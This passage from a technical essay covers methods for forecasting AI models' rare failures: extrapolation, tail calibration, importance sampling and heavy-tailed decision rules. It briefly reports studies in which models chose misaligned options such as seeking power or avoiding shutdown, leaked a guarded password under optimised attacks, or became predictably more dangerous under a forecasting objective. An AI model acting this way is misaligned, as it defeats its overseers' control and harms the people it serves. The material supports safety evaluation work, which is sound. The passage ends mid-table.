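The highest forecast is four times the lowest for an input ten times rarer than the rarest one measured, and about 60 times the lowest for an input a thousand times rarer. It is hard to choose between the rows using the test data. The usual estimate of ξ from the top ten scores has a standard error of about 0.3, which is more than the difference between one row and the next. Reducing the error to 0.1 takes about 100 scores from the tail, which requires a much larger test.

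Jones and colleagues expect the Gumbel type by analogy with training. Sampling more inputs and keeping the worst is a little like running an optimiser for longer, and the logarithm of a model's loss tends to fall in a straight line with the logarithm of training. The analogy is suggestive but not a proof. Even if the Gumbel type is correct, a straight line isn't guaranteed at practical sample sizes. The normal distribution belongs to the same type as the exponential but gives half its forecast.

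### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested the method on 19 topics where a harmful answer would contain dangerous chemical or biological information. A language model wrote 100,000 prompts for each topic. For two Claude models and their base versions, the researchers used 100 to 1,000 of these prompts to predict the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. They also tested how often different system prompts (a developer's standing instructions to a model) led Claude 3.5 Sonnet to choose misaligned options, such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown, in multiple-choice questions.

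The comparison method fits a normal distribution to all the scores, which makes −log p lognormal. The table gives the average absolute error in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means the forecast was ten times too high or too low.

| Quantity forecast | Line through the top ten | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability, harmful information | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of prompts above a threshold, harmful information | 0.8 | 3.7 |
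| Chance of at least one failure, harmful information | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Highest elicitation probability, misaligned choices | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Share of system prompts above one half, misaligned choices | 1.05 | 4.10 |

In the first row, the line underestimated the highest probability 34% of the time and the log-normal 72% of the time. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make a model look safer than it is. The log-normal does worst on the shares because, as in the worked example, a modest error in the riskiest input's probability becomes a very large error in the share of inputs above a threshold.

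These results favour the line, but they don't show that an exponential tail is better than a normal one. The log-normal method fits all of the 100 to 1,000 test scores, most of them far below the top, while the line uses only the ten highest. A normal tail fitted to those ten scores might have done much better than the log-normal, but Jones and colleagues did not try one.

An average error of 1.7 is also large in absolute terms, at a factor of about 50. The line's forecast was within a factor of ten of the outcome 72% of the time. If that percentage and the 1.7 average cover the same forecasts, the rest missed by more than three powers of ten on average, so the forecast errors themselves have a long tail. Increasing the test from 100 prompts to 1,000 cut the line's average error from 2.0 to 1.3 but barely changed the log-normal's.

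In a smaller, more realistic test, the researchers sampled at least 100 full responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku to each prompt and checked them for the harmful information. The average error for the highest probability was 0.17. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted when the highest probability would exceed one half.

None of these deployments was more than 1,000 times the size of the test, and the test and deployment inputs always came from the same source. The method gives a single forecast without an uncertainty interval. A developer who extends the line from 1,000 inputs to a billion is assuming that the line keeps its shape over a range that nobody has checked.

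### Why the line misses

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, separate the error of this forecast into noise, curvature and missing kinds of input.

Even if the tail were perfectly straight, the forecast would still be noisy, because the ten highest scores vary from one test to the next. The noise has the same distribution for every model, apart from a scale that depends on how fast scores rise as inputs become rarer. With ten scores, the forecast is too high on average. This happens because step 3 of the method tends to treat the top scores as slightly more common than they are, which makes the fitted line rise too quickly.

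In the worked example, with 1,000 tests and a million deployment inputs, the average forecast score would correspond to a probability of about 0.13, and the average highest score in deployment to about 0.066. When Jones and colleagues used the method to choose which of two models to use for writing attacks, they saw overestimates that grew with the length of the forecast, which fits this explanation.

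Schwarzer and Niekum derive corrections that remove the average bias exactly, but most of the noise remains. For a deployment about 20 times the size of the test, the typical error is about 3.2 times the amount the score rises when inputs become e (about 2.7) times rarer. In the worked example, the forecast for one input in 20,000 is 0.0086, and an error of that size would move it down to 0.0008 or up to 0.042. No forecast of this general kind could reduce the mean squared error by more than about half.

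Curvature depends on the model. A straight-line forecast is too high if the scores have a lighter tail than the exponential, and too low if they have a heavier one. Schwarzer and Niekum measured several scores, including reply length and toxicity, on real prompts from the WildChat collection and found no common shape. Three of the four main scores seemed to flatten as they approached an upper limit.

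The most dangerous source of error is a kind of input missing from the tests. Suppose one input in 10,000 is a kind of attack that works well on the model. There is about a 90% chance that 1,000 tests would include no such attack, yet a million uses would include about 100. If the tests missed it, the ten highest scores would all come from ordinary inputs, and a line fitted through them would give no information about the attack. Assuming a heavier tail is a poor remedy, because its width would be unrelated to how well the attack works. As with a break in a scaling law, it makes more sense to assign a separate probability to the possibility that the tests missed an important kind of input. By the rule of three, a kind of input absent from 1,000 tests could still make up as much as roughly 0.3% of uses, or 3,000 in a million.

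A change in the mix of users can have the same effect. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two input distributions can be almost identical by common measures of overall difference and still have arbitrarily different one-in-n scores when n is large. So it is not enough to check that test traffic resembles real traffic on average.

They also tested the forecast on 85,601 real prompts marked as toxic in the WildChat dataset. The score was based on the probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word, and each forecast used 44 prompts. For all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters, the median forecast was too low for at least some deployment sizes. At each model's worst size, the true highest probability was between 5 and 246 times the forecast. Larger models were no more or less predictable than smaller ones.

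These factors look worse than those of a typical forecast would, because they come from the least favourable deployment size for each model and from very small tests. But the error for every model was in the opposite direction to the average effect of noise. A developer can't assume this method is cautious just because it usually overestimated in the experiments of Jones and colleagues.

### Training a model to be forecastable

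If common inputs carry no information about a rare kind of input, a better forecasting method can't help. Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model instead. During training, they repeatedly split a large collection of inputs into a small test set and a large simulated deployment, forecast the highest deployment scores from the test set, and adjust the model to reduce the forecast's squared error.

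A model could satisfy this objective by becoming more dangerous in a predictable way. In an early version of the experiment, the error fell, but the highest probability of failure rose from about 0.11 to more than 0.5. The main method therefore lets an input's score influence training only when the change would lower that score.

One test used a small language model instructed to keep a password secret. Each test set had 44 prompts and each deployment had 891. About one prompt in 300 was an optimised attack, so most test sets contained none. The training reduced the squared forecast error on new passwords by a factor of about 60. Training the model only to leak less, or correcting the forecasts afterwards, reduced it by a factor of less than 6. In a second test, a simulated agent had to avoid traps. The training reduced the error 14-fold, and ordinary training for better performance reduced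 it 15-fold. Adding a correction to the forecasts raised these reductions to 52-fold and 26-fold respectively.

The large reductions in error may overstate the improvement, because the method also lowered the risk scores and brought them closer together, and errors shrink when there is less variation to predict. In a later version of the password test, the squared error fell 185-fold, but after Schwarzer and Niekum adjusted for the compression, it was about five times larger than before training. A smaller spread of risk is still a benefit, but it doesn't mean the tail has become straighter.

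Their first attempts on real toxic prompts failed in a different way. A penalty meant to keep the model's ordinary behaviour unchanged covered the token that opens its reasoning but not the first token of its reply. The forecasts improved, but the replies degenerated, mostly into strings of asterisks. Schwarzer and Niekum do not count those runs as evidence for the method.

A gentler version limits how far each score can move from its original value and how much the tail can shrink. It reduced the squared error 4.4-fold on the password test and 3.2-fold on the toxic prompts, and most of that reduction remained after the adjustment for compression. The forecast improved for 33 of 40 held-out groups of toxic prompts. The models trained on toxic prompts answered 79 of 80 ordinary questions normally.

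These are promising results for small models and narrow measures of failure. The largest model had 8 billion parameters, and the language-model scores covered only one token. Training also requires scoring a deployment-sized collection of inputs, so it saves little unless the developer will later need many forecasts, each from a small test. A model trained against one measure of risk may also learn to fail in ways the measure misses, which is a reason to check it with other tests. When Schwarzer and Niekum sampled longer replies from a 4-billion-parameter model, the untrained version leaked the password in 388 of 8,064 replies and the trained version in none.

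### When the harm adds up

Sometimes the developer cares about the total harm from many failures rather than the single worst input. The size of each failure then matters as well as its probability, and the type of tail strongly affects how much data the developer needs.

Huang, Lam and Liu (2024), in *Propagation of Input Tail Uncertainty in Rare-Event Estimation*, study the chance that the sum of n independent quantities exceeds a high threshold. The analyst estimates this chance by resampling N past observations. With light tails, a very large total usually comes from many quantities that are all somewhat larger than normal, and the data contain plenty of those. With power-law tails, it usually comes from one enormous value, probably larger than any in the data. If so, the estimate is close to zero however many times the analyst resamples.

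A rough calculation of the number of observations needed to estimate a probability p gives about n^(1 + √(−2·log(p)/n)) for an exponential tail and more than n/p for a power-law tail. With n = 10 and p = 0.00001, that is about 330 observations for the exponential tail and more than a million for the power-law tail.

The simulations broadly agree. For the same n and p, estimates from 1,000 observations of light-tailed distributions were about as good as estimates from a million observations of power-law ones. For sums of 100 quantities and a probability of about one in 10 million, even 100 million observations were too few for the two heaviest tails tested, and most estimates were close to zero.

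Knowing nearly all of a heavy-tailed distribution is also not enough to estimate the probability of a large total. In another simulation, Huang and colleagues used the exact distribution of each quantity but removed the top 0.1%. When the quantities followed a Student-t distribution with ν = 2.5 or 4, this eliminated almost all of the probability of a large total.

Bootstrap intervals were too narrow when the sample lacked the largest values, because every resample lacked them too. Fitting an extreme-value tail to the data helped somewhat but introduced a bias. The estimated tail index, which is ν for a Student-t, was more useful as a warning, because a low value correctly identified the cases where the intervals were too narrow and the analyst needed more data. For rare failures, collecting enough data may be infeasible unless testers deliberately seek out dangerous inputs and reweight the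 results, as in importance sampling.

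## Testing whether the stated tail probabilities are right

A single outcome can't show that a stated probability of 1% was wrong. Testing it takes a record of many forecasts, and the usual summaries of such a record mostly measure accuracy on ordinary outcomes. People forecasting a model's loss have to work with whatever record exists, but testers estimating a failure rate can sometimes produce the rare outcomes deliberately and then correct the estimate for having done so.

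### The ordinary check

The usual check is to find where each outcome falls in its forecast distribution. If F is the forecast's cumulative distribution and y is the outcome, the position is F(y), the probability the forecaster gave to values no higher than y. Statisticians call this the probability integral transform. If the stated probabilities are right, the positions are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so each tenth of the range contains about a tenth of the outcomes.

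Suppose that forecast errors follow a Student-t distribution with ν = 3, but the forecaster uses a normal distribution with the same quartiles. The lowest and highest tenths of the forecast distribution then each contain 12.1% of the outcomes instead of 10%. In 100 forecasts, that is about two extra outcomes in each tenth, which could easily be chance. But 3.4% of the outcomes fall outside the forecaster's 99.9% interval, 34 times the expected number. Counting outcomes by tenths misses this excess because the outer tenths also contain about six times as many outcomes that fall inside that interval.

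Mistakes in different forecasts can also cancel out. *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (Allen, Koh and colleagues, 2025) describes a case where the outcomes are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Each forecast puts half its probability on that range and half on either −1 to 0 or 1 to 2, chosen at random. The outcomes' positions within their forecasts are then perfectly even, although the forecasts give an average probability of 25% to values above 1, which never occur.

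### Occurrence and severity

Allen and colleagues propose two checks on the outcomes above a high threshold t. One compares how many there were with how many the forecasts implied:

occurrence ratio = (number of outcomes above t) / (sum of the forecast probabilities of exceeding t)

A ratio above 1 means that the forecasts made large outcomes too improbable. The other check concerns severity, or how far beyond the threshold the outcomes went. For each outcome above t, it calculates

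(F(y) − F(t)) / (1 − F(t))

which is the outcome's position within the part of the forecast distribution beyond t. These positions should also spread evenly between 0 and 1. A forecaster is tail calibrated if the ratio approaches 1 and the positions become even as the threshold rises. For loss forecasts, the threshold can be a number of standard errors, with separate checks for losses that were too high and too low.

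A forecaster can pass either check and fail the other. If the stated tail probabilities are all a tenth of the true ones, the forecaster passes the severity check but the occurrence ratio is 10. Allen and colleagues describe a misinformed forecaster who does the opposite. Each outcome comes from an exponential distribution whose scale varies from case to case. The forecaster also uses exponential distributions, whose scales vary just as much but are unrelated to the true ones. On average, the forecasts give the right probability of exceeding any threshold, so the occurrence ratio is 1. But most very large outcomes occur when the true scale is large, and the forecast scale is usually ordinary then, so the forecaster fails the severity check.

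The resulting error in severity can be large. If the tail of the pooled outcomes falls as the fourth power of distance, and 1% of the outcomes exceed a threshold, then about 77% of those exceed it by more than the forecast's median excess. A developer would have the same problem if it gave wide intervals to some training runs and narrow intervals to others, but chose the wrong runs for each.

Allen and colleagues also tested forecasts of daily rainfall at 112 stations in central Europe, using 81,548 forecast-outcome pairs. Two of the methods differed only in the distribution they fitted. One used a logistic distribution, which has exponential tails, and the other used a generalized extreme value distribution, which can have a power-law tail. The logistic forecasts scored about 1% better on average, but their tails were much too light. At thresholds of 10 and 15 mm, roughly the 99th and 99.5th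 percentiles, tests of both occurrence and severity decisively rejected the logistic forecasts.

The extreme-value forecasts did far better, though their p-values were still low for severity at 10 mm (0.01) and occurrence at 15 mm (0.04). These tests treat every pair as independent, although one storm can bring heavy rain to many stations, so they probably overstate the evidence against both methods.

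### One large miss can decide a ranking

Forecasters usually compare methods by an average score, such as the average log score. The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability density that the forecast gave to the actual outcome, so higher is better. This table compares a standard normal with a Student-t that has ν = 3 and the same scale.

| Miss, in scale units | Normal | Student-t, ν = 3 | Student-t's lead |
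|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.92 | −1.00 | −0.08 |
| 1 | −1.42 | −1.58 | −0.16 |
| 2 | −2.92 | −2.70 | 0.22 |
| 3 | −5.42 | −3.77 | 1.65 |
| 5 | −13.42 | −5.47 | 7.95 |

If the errors are standard normal, the normal distribution scores better by about 0.07 per forecast on average. A single error of five units therefore wipes out the advantage it gains over about 115 ordinary forecasts.

If the errors follow the Student-t, it leads the normal by 0.65 on average. All of that lead comes from the 6% of errors larger than three units, and the normal does slightly better on the rest. A record of 20 forecasts has about a 30% chance of containing no error that large, in which case the score would tend to favour the normal. Most of the lead also arises because the normal's scale is too narrow. Widening the normal to match the Student-t's variance cuts the lead to 0.19.

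The rainfall study used a different score, the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). It adds up the squared gap between the forecast's cumulative probability and a step from 0 to 1 at the outcome, so lower is better. For large misses, the score grows only in proportion to the miss. For a miss of five units, the Student-t's advantage over the normal is about 0.22 on this score, compared with 7.95 on the log score. This insensitivity helps explain how two rainfall methods with very different tails could score within 1% of each other.

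### Why an average score cannot identify the tail

*Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties* (Brehmer and Strokorb, 2019) proves that this problem affects every proper scoring rule, meaning every score on which the true distribution has the best possible average.

Let G be the true distribution and F one with a heavier tail. Write S(F, G) for the average score of forecast F when the outcomes come from G, with higher scores better. Now mix a small amount λ of F into G:

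M = (1 − λ)G + λF

However small λ is, M has the heavy tail of F, because far enough out F accounts for nearly all of its probability. When the outcomes come from M, propriety means that M scores at least as well as G. When they come from F, M scores no better than F. Since an average score under M is the weighted average of the scores under G and F, these two facts give

S(G, G) − S(M, G) ≤ (λ/(1 − λ)) · (S(F, F) − S(G, F))

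The right-hand side shrinks to zero as λ does. If G is the standard normal, F is the Student-t with ν = 3, and λ is 0.001, the average log scores of G and M differ by at most 0.00065. But M gives a miss of more than ten units a probability of about two in a million, while G gives it a probability of about 10^−23.

Brehmer and Strokorb also show that no score can give forecasters a strict incentive to report ν itself truthfully. A mixture of two power-law tails has the ν of the heavier one, however small its share, so the correct ν jumps once the mixture contains any of the heavier tail. Average scores change smoothly with the proportions, so they cannot reproduce this jump. Allen and colleagues add that the result about whole distributions still holds for several scoring rules used together.

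Forecasters can still score less extreme features of the tail. Brehmer and Strokorb point to high quantiles, such as the limit that a loss should exceed only 1% of the time, and to expected shortfall, the average outcome beyond such a limit. Expected shortfall has to be scored together with the quantile. Most decisions depend on quantities like these, and a developer rarely needs to know whether the tail is a power law beyond the values any run will reach.

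### Training forecasts for tail calibration

With enough data, forecasters can make tail calibration part of the fitting procedure. Wessel, Schillinger and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models*, did this for three-day-ahead forecasts of wind speed at 124 UK weather stations. They counted speeds above 12.5 metres per second, about the top 2.5%, as extreme.

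They first trained models on the CRPS alone. One was a neural network that outputs a bell-shaped distribution. They trained it 100 times from different random starts, and all 100 versions had nearly the same average score and passed the ordinary check. Yet some were reasonably well calibrated in the tail and others were badly wrong, purely because of randomness in training. The score was therefore almost no help in picking a version with a well-calibrated tail.

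Wessel and colleagues then added either a tail penalty or a weighted score to the training objective. The tail penalty measures tail miscalibration directly, by combining occurrence and severity. The weighted score is a version of the CRPS that counts only the range above the threshold. The table shows the changes on new data compared with training on the CRPS alone.

| Model | Added term | Tail miscalibration | Overall miscalibration | CRPS |
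|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple linear model | Tail penalty | 65% lower | 187% higher | 4.77% worse |
| Simple linear model | Weighted score | 45% lower | 14% higher | 0.09% worse |
| Neural network | Tail penalty | 2% lower | 16% higher | 0.12% worse |
| Neural network | Weighted score | 49% lower | 10% lower | 0.11% worse |
| Generative network | Tail penalty | 57% lower | 42% higher | 0.98% worse |
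| Generative network | Weighted score | 49% lower | 1% lower | 0.15% worse |

The simple model's overall miscalibration rose by 187%, but from a small starting value, and its tail miscalibration fell by more in absolute terms. The weighted score seems the better choice because it removed nearly half of the tail miscalibration in every model with little downside. Either term could make networks that were already well calibrated in the tail slightly worse.

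In an experiment whose objective covered only severity, the severities became more even, but every other measure got much worse because nothing kept the probability of an extreme wind speed realistic.

This approach needs more data than is available for scaling laws. The wind models were fitted to roughly 2,000 extreme speeds, while a developer may have 20 past forecast errors in total.

### How many forecasts a test needs

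Suppose a forecaster has made 100 independent forecasts and no outcome has fallen outside the 99% limits. By the exact version of the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on the true miss rate is 2.95%, so the record is compatible with misses almost three times as common as the forecaster stated. Correct limits would produce such a record 37% of the time. For 99.9% limits, the same clean record is compatible with a miss rate about 30 times the stated one.

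A forecaster needs about 300 forecasts to detect that limits with a stated miss rate of 1% have a true miss rate of 3%. If the stated rate were right, the forecaster would expect three misses, and could reject that rate after seeing seven or more. Seven or more misses would occur about 3% of the time if the true rate were 1%, and about 80% of the time if it were 3%. For 99.9% limits, detecting a true miss rate three times the stated one takes about 3,000 forecasts.

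Occurrence ratios from short records are similarly imprecise. If the forecasts implied one miss and four occurred, the ratio is 4, with a 95% interval from about 1.1 to 10.

Severity can be more informative when a miss is very large. Suppose one outcome lands five standard errors above a normal forecast. Among outcomes beyond the upper 99% limit, the probability of a miss at least that large is one in 17,000 under the normal, but about 19% under a Student-t with ν = 3 and the same scale. One event can therefore be strong evidence against a light tail, unless it is a recording mistake. A short record without large misses is much weaker evidence for a light tail, as the earlier example with 20 errors showed.

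### A backtest for scaling laws

A backtest applies a forecasting method to old data and compares its forecasts with what happened next. The earlier procedure for setting ν and the scale already used backtests that hid a ladder's largest runs, so testing the finished interval requires ladders that were not used to build it.

1. Write down the whole method in advance, including the form of the curve, the error model, ν, the scale factor and any weight on a break.
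2. Collect ladders that differ in their data, code or training recipe, including ladders whose largest run went badly.
3. In each ladder, hide enough of the largest runs that the jump to the target is as long as the planned one. A method that works over a factor of 10 in compute may fail over a factor of 1,000.
4. Forecast the largest hidden run. Record its position in the predictive distribution, its log score, and whether it fell outside the 80%, 90% and 99% limits, and on which side.
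5. Count each ladder once. To measure the uncertainty of the results, resample whole ladders instead of single runs.

The last step matters because forecasts from one fitted line share much of their error. In the six-run example, the errors at 10^23 and 10^23.5 have a correlation of 0.79 even if the line is straight. Ten held-out runs with errors this correlated give about as much information about the average error as 1.2 independent runs.

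Misses on the same ladder share other errors too. Every miss is divided by the same estimate of the scatter, so if that estimate is half the true value, every miss looks twice as large as it should. A bend in the curve pushes all the larger runs to the same side of the forecast. Repeating the forecast from different cut-off points on one ladder therefore adds little evidence. For testing tail probabilities, the four published ladders that Mlodozeniec and Frei studied are closer to four observations than to several hundred.

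If the 90% limits are correct, 20 independent ladders would produce two misses on average, and six or more only about 1% of the time. Twenty ladders are therefore enough to detect a badly misjudged scale. They provide almost no evidence about the 99.9% limits, which have to be based on larger records from other fields, such as Bailey's.

A developer who adjusts the method after seeing the results can no longer test it on the same ladders. Published ladders may also make any method look more accurate than it is, because developers have less reason to publish a run that diverged.

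### Making rare failures common

Checking a failure rate of one in a million by direct sampling takes millions of samples. Importance sampling can reduce that number. The tester samples from an altered version of the system in which failures are more common, then weights each failure to correct for the alteration.

Let p(x) be the probability that the real system produces output x, and q(x) the probability that the altered version does. Let h(x) be 1 if x is a failure and 0 otherwise. With n outputs drawn from the altered version, the estimate of the real failure rate is

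(1/n) · Σ h(xᵢ) · p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

Suppose the real failure rate is one in a million, the altered version fails once in 100 outputs, and every failure has become more likely by the same factor of 10,000. Each failure then has a weight of 0.0001. A sample of 1,000 outputs from the altered version contains about ten failures, and the estimate is 10 × 0.0001/1,000, or one in a million. Direct sampling would take about 10 million outputs to find ten failures.

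The estimate is exactly right on average if the altered version can produce every failure that the real system can. In practice this condition is too weak, because almost every individual estimate can still be too low. Suppose half of the real failures take form A and half take form B, and the alteration makes A common but leaves B as rare as before. A sample of 1,000 will nearly always contain about ten A failures and no B failures, so the estimate will be half the true rate. About once in 2,000 such samples, a B failure appears with a weight of 1 and raises the estimate to 0.001, which is a thousand times too high.

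The weights can therefore be heavy-tailed too. Long outputs make this worse, because the weight of a reply is the product of its tokens' ratios. A 2% difference per token, always in the same direction, grows to a factor of about 50 over 200 tokens.

### Savings reported in 2026

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) estimated how often five language models gave a harmful reply to each of 313 requests. The estimates matched those from direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and about 500 samples were enough to estimate rates near one in 10,000.

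The comparison is weakest for the rarest failures. Its reference values came from 10,000 direct samples per request, and it excluded requests with no failures in those samples. A request with a true failure rate of one in 100,000 would usually be excluded. If it were included, its reference value would be at least one in 10,000, which is at least ten times the true rate.

*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by choosing events whose probabilities could be established independently. It tested more than 300 events, some as rare as one in a billion, on two models with about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters. The easiest setting to verify was whether particular tokens appeared in the output. There, for events rarer than one in 10 million, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as direct sampling, including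 the compute used to prepare the altered model.

Yang and colleagues measured accuracy by repeating each estimate and finding the error that 95% of the repeats stayed within. They chose this over mean squared error, which is dominated by rare, huge errors that a limited number of repeats may miss. With 128 samples per estimate on the smaller model, the error averaged 1.2 powers of ten, a factor of about 16, for events rarer than one in 10 million. That is impressive for so few samples, but the measure excludes the worst 5% of estimates, where a rare failure with a huge weight would appear.

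In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) changed the mix of test questions and left the model unchanged. They generated about 100,000 versions of each of nine arithmetic problems by changing names and numbers. Failures clustered heavily. For one model on one problem, 81% of failures occurred when one number had a particular value. Sampling failure-prone versions more often, then reweighting the results to correct for this, reduced the number of questions needed by a factor of about 1 to 156, usually by more than 2. The method barely helped when failures were spread widely, as in one case with a failure rate of 2.6%.

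They also limited the weights by mixing in a share λ of the original questions. Every question then has at least λ times its original probability, so no weight can exceed 1/λ. This does not find missing failures, because with λ at 0.1, a kind of failure that the altered mix would otherwise leave out appears a tenth as often as in direct sampling, and the maximum weight is 10.

Kim and colleagues checked their 99% intervals from 100 repeated samples against a nearly exact failure rate, and reported savings only for settings whose intervals passed. A tester with a new problem would have no such rate to check against, and so might choose a setting whose intervals are too narrow.

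### When some kinds of failure never appear

The clearest evidence of underestimation comes from Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*. They compared estimates with direct counts for 41 failure rates in code written by versions of one 8-billion-parameter model. Besides reweighting, they tried extrapolating from the same altered sample. They estimated how quickly the logarithm of the failure rate changes with the adjustable strength of the alteration, then extended a straight line with that slope back to the unaltered model.

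Both methods worked well on short expressions, where failures take a single form. Longer functions can fail in several ways, so for these Reichherzer and colleagues calculated the share of real failures whose form also appeared in the altered sample. The table shows six of the 12 cases, with each estimate divided by the direct count, so a value of 1 means the two match exactly.

| Share of real failures with a sampled form | Direct failure rate | Reweighting | Extrapolation |
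|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.00012 | 0.013 | 1.31 |
| 0% | 0.00010 | 11 | 0.86 |
| 12% | 0.00008 | 0.041 | 0.12 |
| 61% | 0.0011 | 4.56 | 1.26 |
| 90% | 0.0039 | 1.32 | 5.03 |
| 99% | 0.029 | 1.02 | 1.16 |

In the first row, the reweighted estimate was only 1.3% of the true rate, with a 95% bootstrap interval of 0.8% to 2%, so it looked both precise and reassuring. The interval missed the true rate because resampling can't reveal a form of failure that the sample never contained. In the second row, one rare failure with a large weight made the estimate far too high, as in the example with forms A and B.

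The extrapolation was within a factor of three of the direct count in 37 of the 41 cases. It avoided the worst errors because it only requires the observed failures to show how the total rate changes. It still assumes a straight line, and it was about eight times too low in one case and five times too high in another.

Testers can't calculate the share in the first column without the direct count they are trying to avoid. But they can compare the two estimates, since a large gap between them is a warning, and they can run a direct sample of moderate size. If importance sampling gives a rate of one in a million and 100,000 direct samples contain two failures, something is wrong, because the chance of two or more at that rate is about 0.5%. If the direct samples contain no failures, the rule of three still gives an upper bound of three in 100,000 that doesn't depend on the weights.

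An estimate from an altered model usually applies to only one prompt, even if it is accurate. Angell and colleagues found that harmless rewording could change a request's failure probability by several powers of ten. Forecasts of the riskiest input's failure probability, like those of Jones and colleagues, can use estimates for many prompts, but those prompts still have to represent real use.

### Splitting a failure into stages

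Some methods can estimate rare failure rates without altering the model. If an output has to pass through six stages to become a failure, and one in ten of the outputs that reach each stage gets through it, the failure rate is one in a million. Testers can estimate the pass rate at each stage from a few hundred samples by repeatedly restarting generation from the partial outputs that have got furthest.

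In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) use a model's internal activity to judge which unfinished replies are most likely to fail, and direct more of the sampling to those. They report that this gives more efficient and reliable estimates than direct sampling. Failures with no early sign would probably remain hard to find.

Parulekar and Liu built a staged estimator that works on the model's internal activity instead of its text, and compared it with an older method that tends to overestimate rare probabilities. The ranking depended on how they penalised errors. One common penalty, for a true probability q and an estimate r, is

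q/r − ln(q/r) − 1

On this scale, the penalty is 6.7 for a tenfold underestimate and 1.4 for a tenfold overestimate. The older method could score better because its overestimates added little penalty. When overestimates and underestimates by the same factor received about the same penalty, the staged estimator did better on two of the three small models and almost tied on the third. A developer deciding whether a model is safe to release may prefer the estimator that tends to overestimate, while one who has to investigate every alarm may prefer the less biased one.

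## Making decisions with a heavy-tailed forecast

Most decision rules multiply the loss from each outcome by its probability and add up the results. With a heavy-tailed forecast, this sum may be infinite, or finite but dependent almost entirely on outcomes that nobody has observed. Economists have argued about this problem since the early 2000s, mostly in connection with climate change, and several of their remedies also apply to AI forecasts.

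### Why the mean can be infinite

Let X be a positive quantity, such as a cost, and let y = ln X have a predictive density f(y). The mean of X is the area under e^y·f(y). If f is normal with centre μ and scale σ, completing the square gives

y − (y − μ)²/(2σ²) = μ + σ²/2 − (y − μ − σ²)²/(2σ²)

The last term is the exponent of another normal density, which has an area of one, so the mean is exp(μ + σ²/2). If f is a Student-t, it falls like y^−(ν+1) far out, and the product behaves like

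e^y / y^(ν+1)

An exponential eventually outgrows any power, so for every finite ν this product grows without limit and the area under it is infinite.

The compute needed to reach a target loss is a quantity of this kind. In the six-run example, the central estimate for reaching a loss of 1.98 is 10^23.5 operations. Dividing the widened standard error of 0.0173 on the log10 excess loss by the exponent of 0.15 gives a scale of about 0.115 on the log10 of compute, or a factor of 1.3. The mean compute is only 4% above the median if the log10 of compute follows a normal distribution, but it is infinite if the log10 follows a Student-t distribution with ν = 4.

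The mean is infinite because of very improbable outcomes. With ν = 4, the contributions to the mean shrink until compute reaches about 140 times the median, then grow. The chance of exceeding that level is roughly one in 40,000. With ν = 100, the contributions start to grow only at about 10^44 times the median.

This conversion also treats the exponent as known. If the true exponent were zero, no amount of compute would reach the target, and even a normal distribution for the exponent has some density at zero, about 40 standard errors from the estimate. Strictly speaking, the mean is therefore infinite under the normal distribution too. An infinite mean is a sign of a problem with the calculation, and a developer can't use it to decide how much compute to buy.

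### The dismal theorem

Economists often assume that the value of an extra unit of consumption to someone who already consumes c is proportional to c^−η, where η measures aversion to risk. With η = 2, halving a person's consumption makes an extra unit worth four times as much to them. If ln c is normal, the expected value of an extra unit is finite. If ln c is a Student-t, the lower tail makes that expected value infinite, by the same argument as before.

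Geweke (2001) showed in *A note on some limitations of CRRA utility* that under the standard model of constant relative risk aversion (CRRA), whether expected utility exists can depend on small changes to the distribution or to the prior information.

*On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman, 2009) builds on Geweke's example. In the simplest case, consumption growth is normal on the log scale, but people have to learn its spread from a finite number of observations. Averaging over the possible spreads produces a Student-t, as it does for a prediction interval. People would then give up an unlimited amount today for one guaranteed extra unit of consumption in the future. More observations raise ν, but the amount stays unlimited for any finite number of them.

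To get a finite answer, Weitzman set a minimum level of consumption and tied it to a parameter λ, which measures how much consumption society would give up to slightly reduce the risk of its destruction. Under his "dismal theorem", the value of future consumption grows without limit as λ increases. The theorem applies to a wide range of distributions with an unknown scale, including some that would have strict limits if the scale were known.

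A finite λ makes the answer finite, but the answer then depends on λ. In Weitzman's example, where η is 2 and λ is 1,000, society would pay about 83% of its consumption to avoid a 0.5% chance of a life-ending catastrophe. With λ at 100, the same formula gives 33%.

### Replies from Nordhaus and Pindyck

William Nordhaus, who pioneered the economic modelling of climate change, argued in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (Nordhaus, 2010) that a heavy tail is not enough for the theorem to hold. He gives consumption, rather than its logarithm, a power-law tail near zero, with density proportional to c^k. The expected value of an extra unit of consumption is then finite whenever η is less than k + 1. Nordhaus estimated the tail from falls in output per person in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. Most of the estimated exponents were around 4, although the largest falls gave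 about 2.4. With an exponent of 3, the expected value is infinite only if η is at least 4, which is higher than economists normally assume. But these were national disasters in a world that mostly kept functioning, so they are limited evidence about a global disaster.

Nordhaus also objected to the assumption that zero consumption is infinitely bad. That assumption implies that society should pay $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid no matter how small the chance of a collision.

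His most useful point for other fields is that the very worst asteroids may dominate the expected loss without affecting which policy is best, if no available policy could stop them. A forecaster should therefore work out how the tail changes the difference between policies before considering the total expected loss.

In *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy*, Pindyck (2010) capped the value of an extra unit of consumption. He compared an exponential distribution for future warming with a Pareto distribution, which has a power-law tail. Both give about a 10% chance of more than 4.5°C. With η = 2 and an extra unit worth 1 if there is no warming, his formulas give these expected values for an extra unit.

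| Warming at which the value stops rising | Exponential | Pareto |
|---|---|---|
| 6°C | 11.2 | 9.0 |
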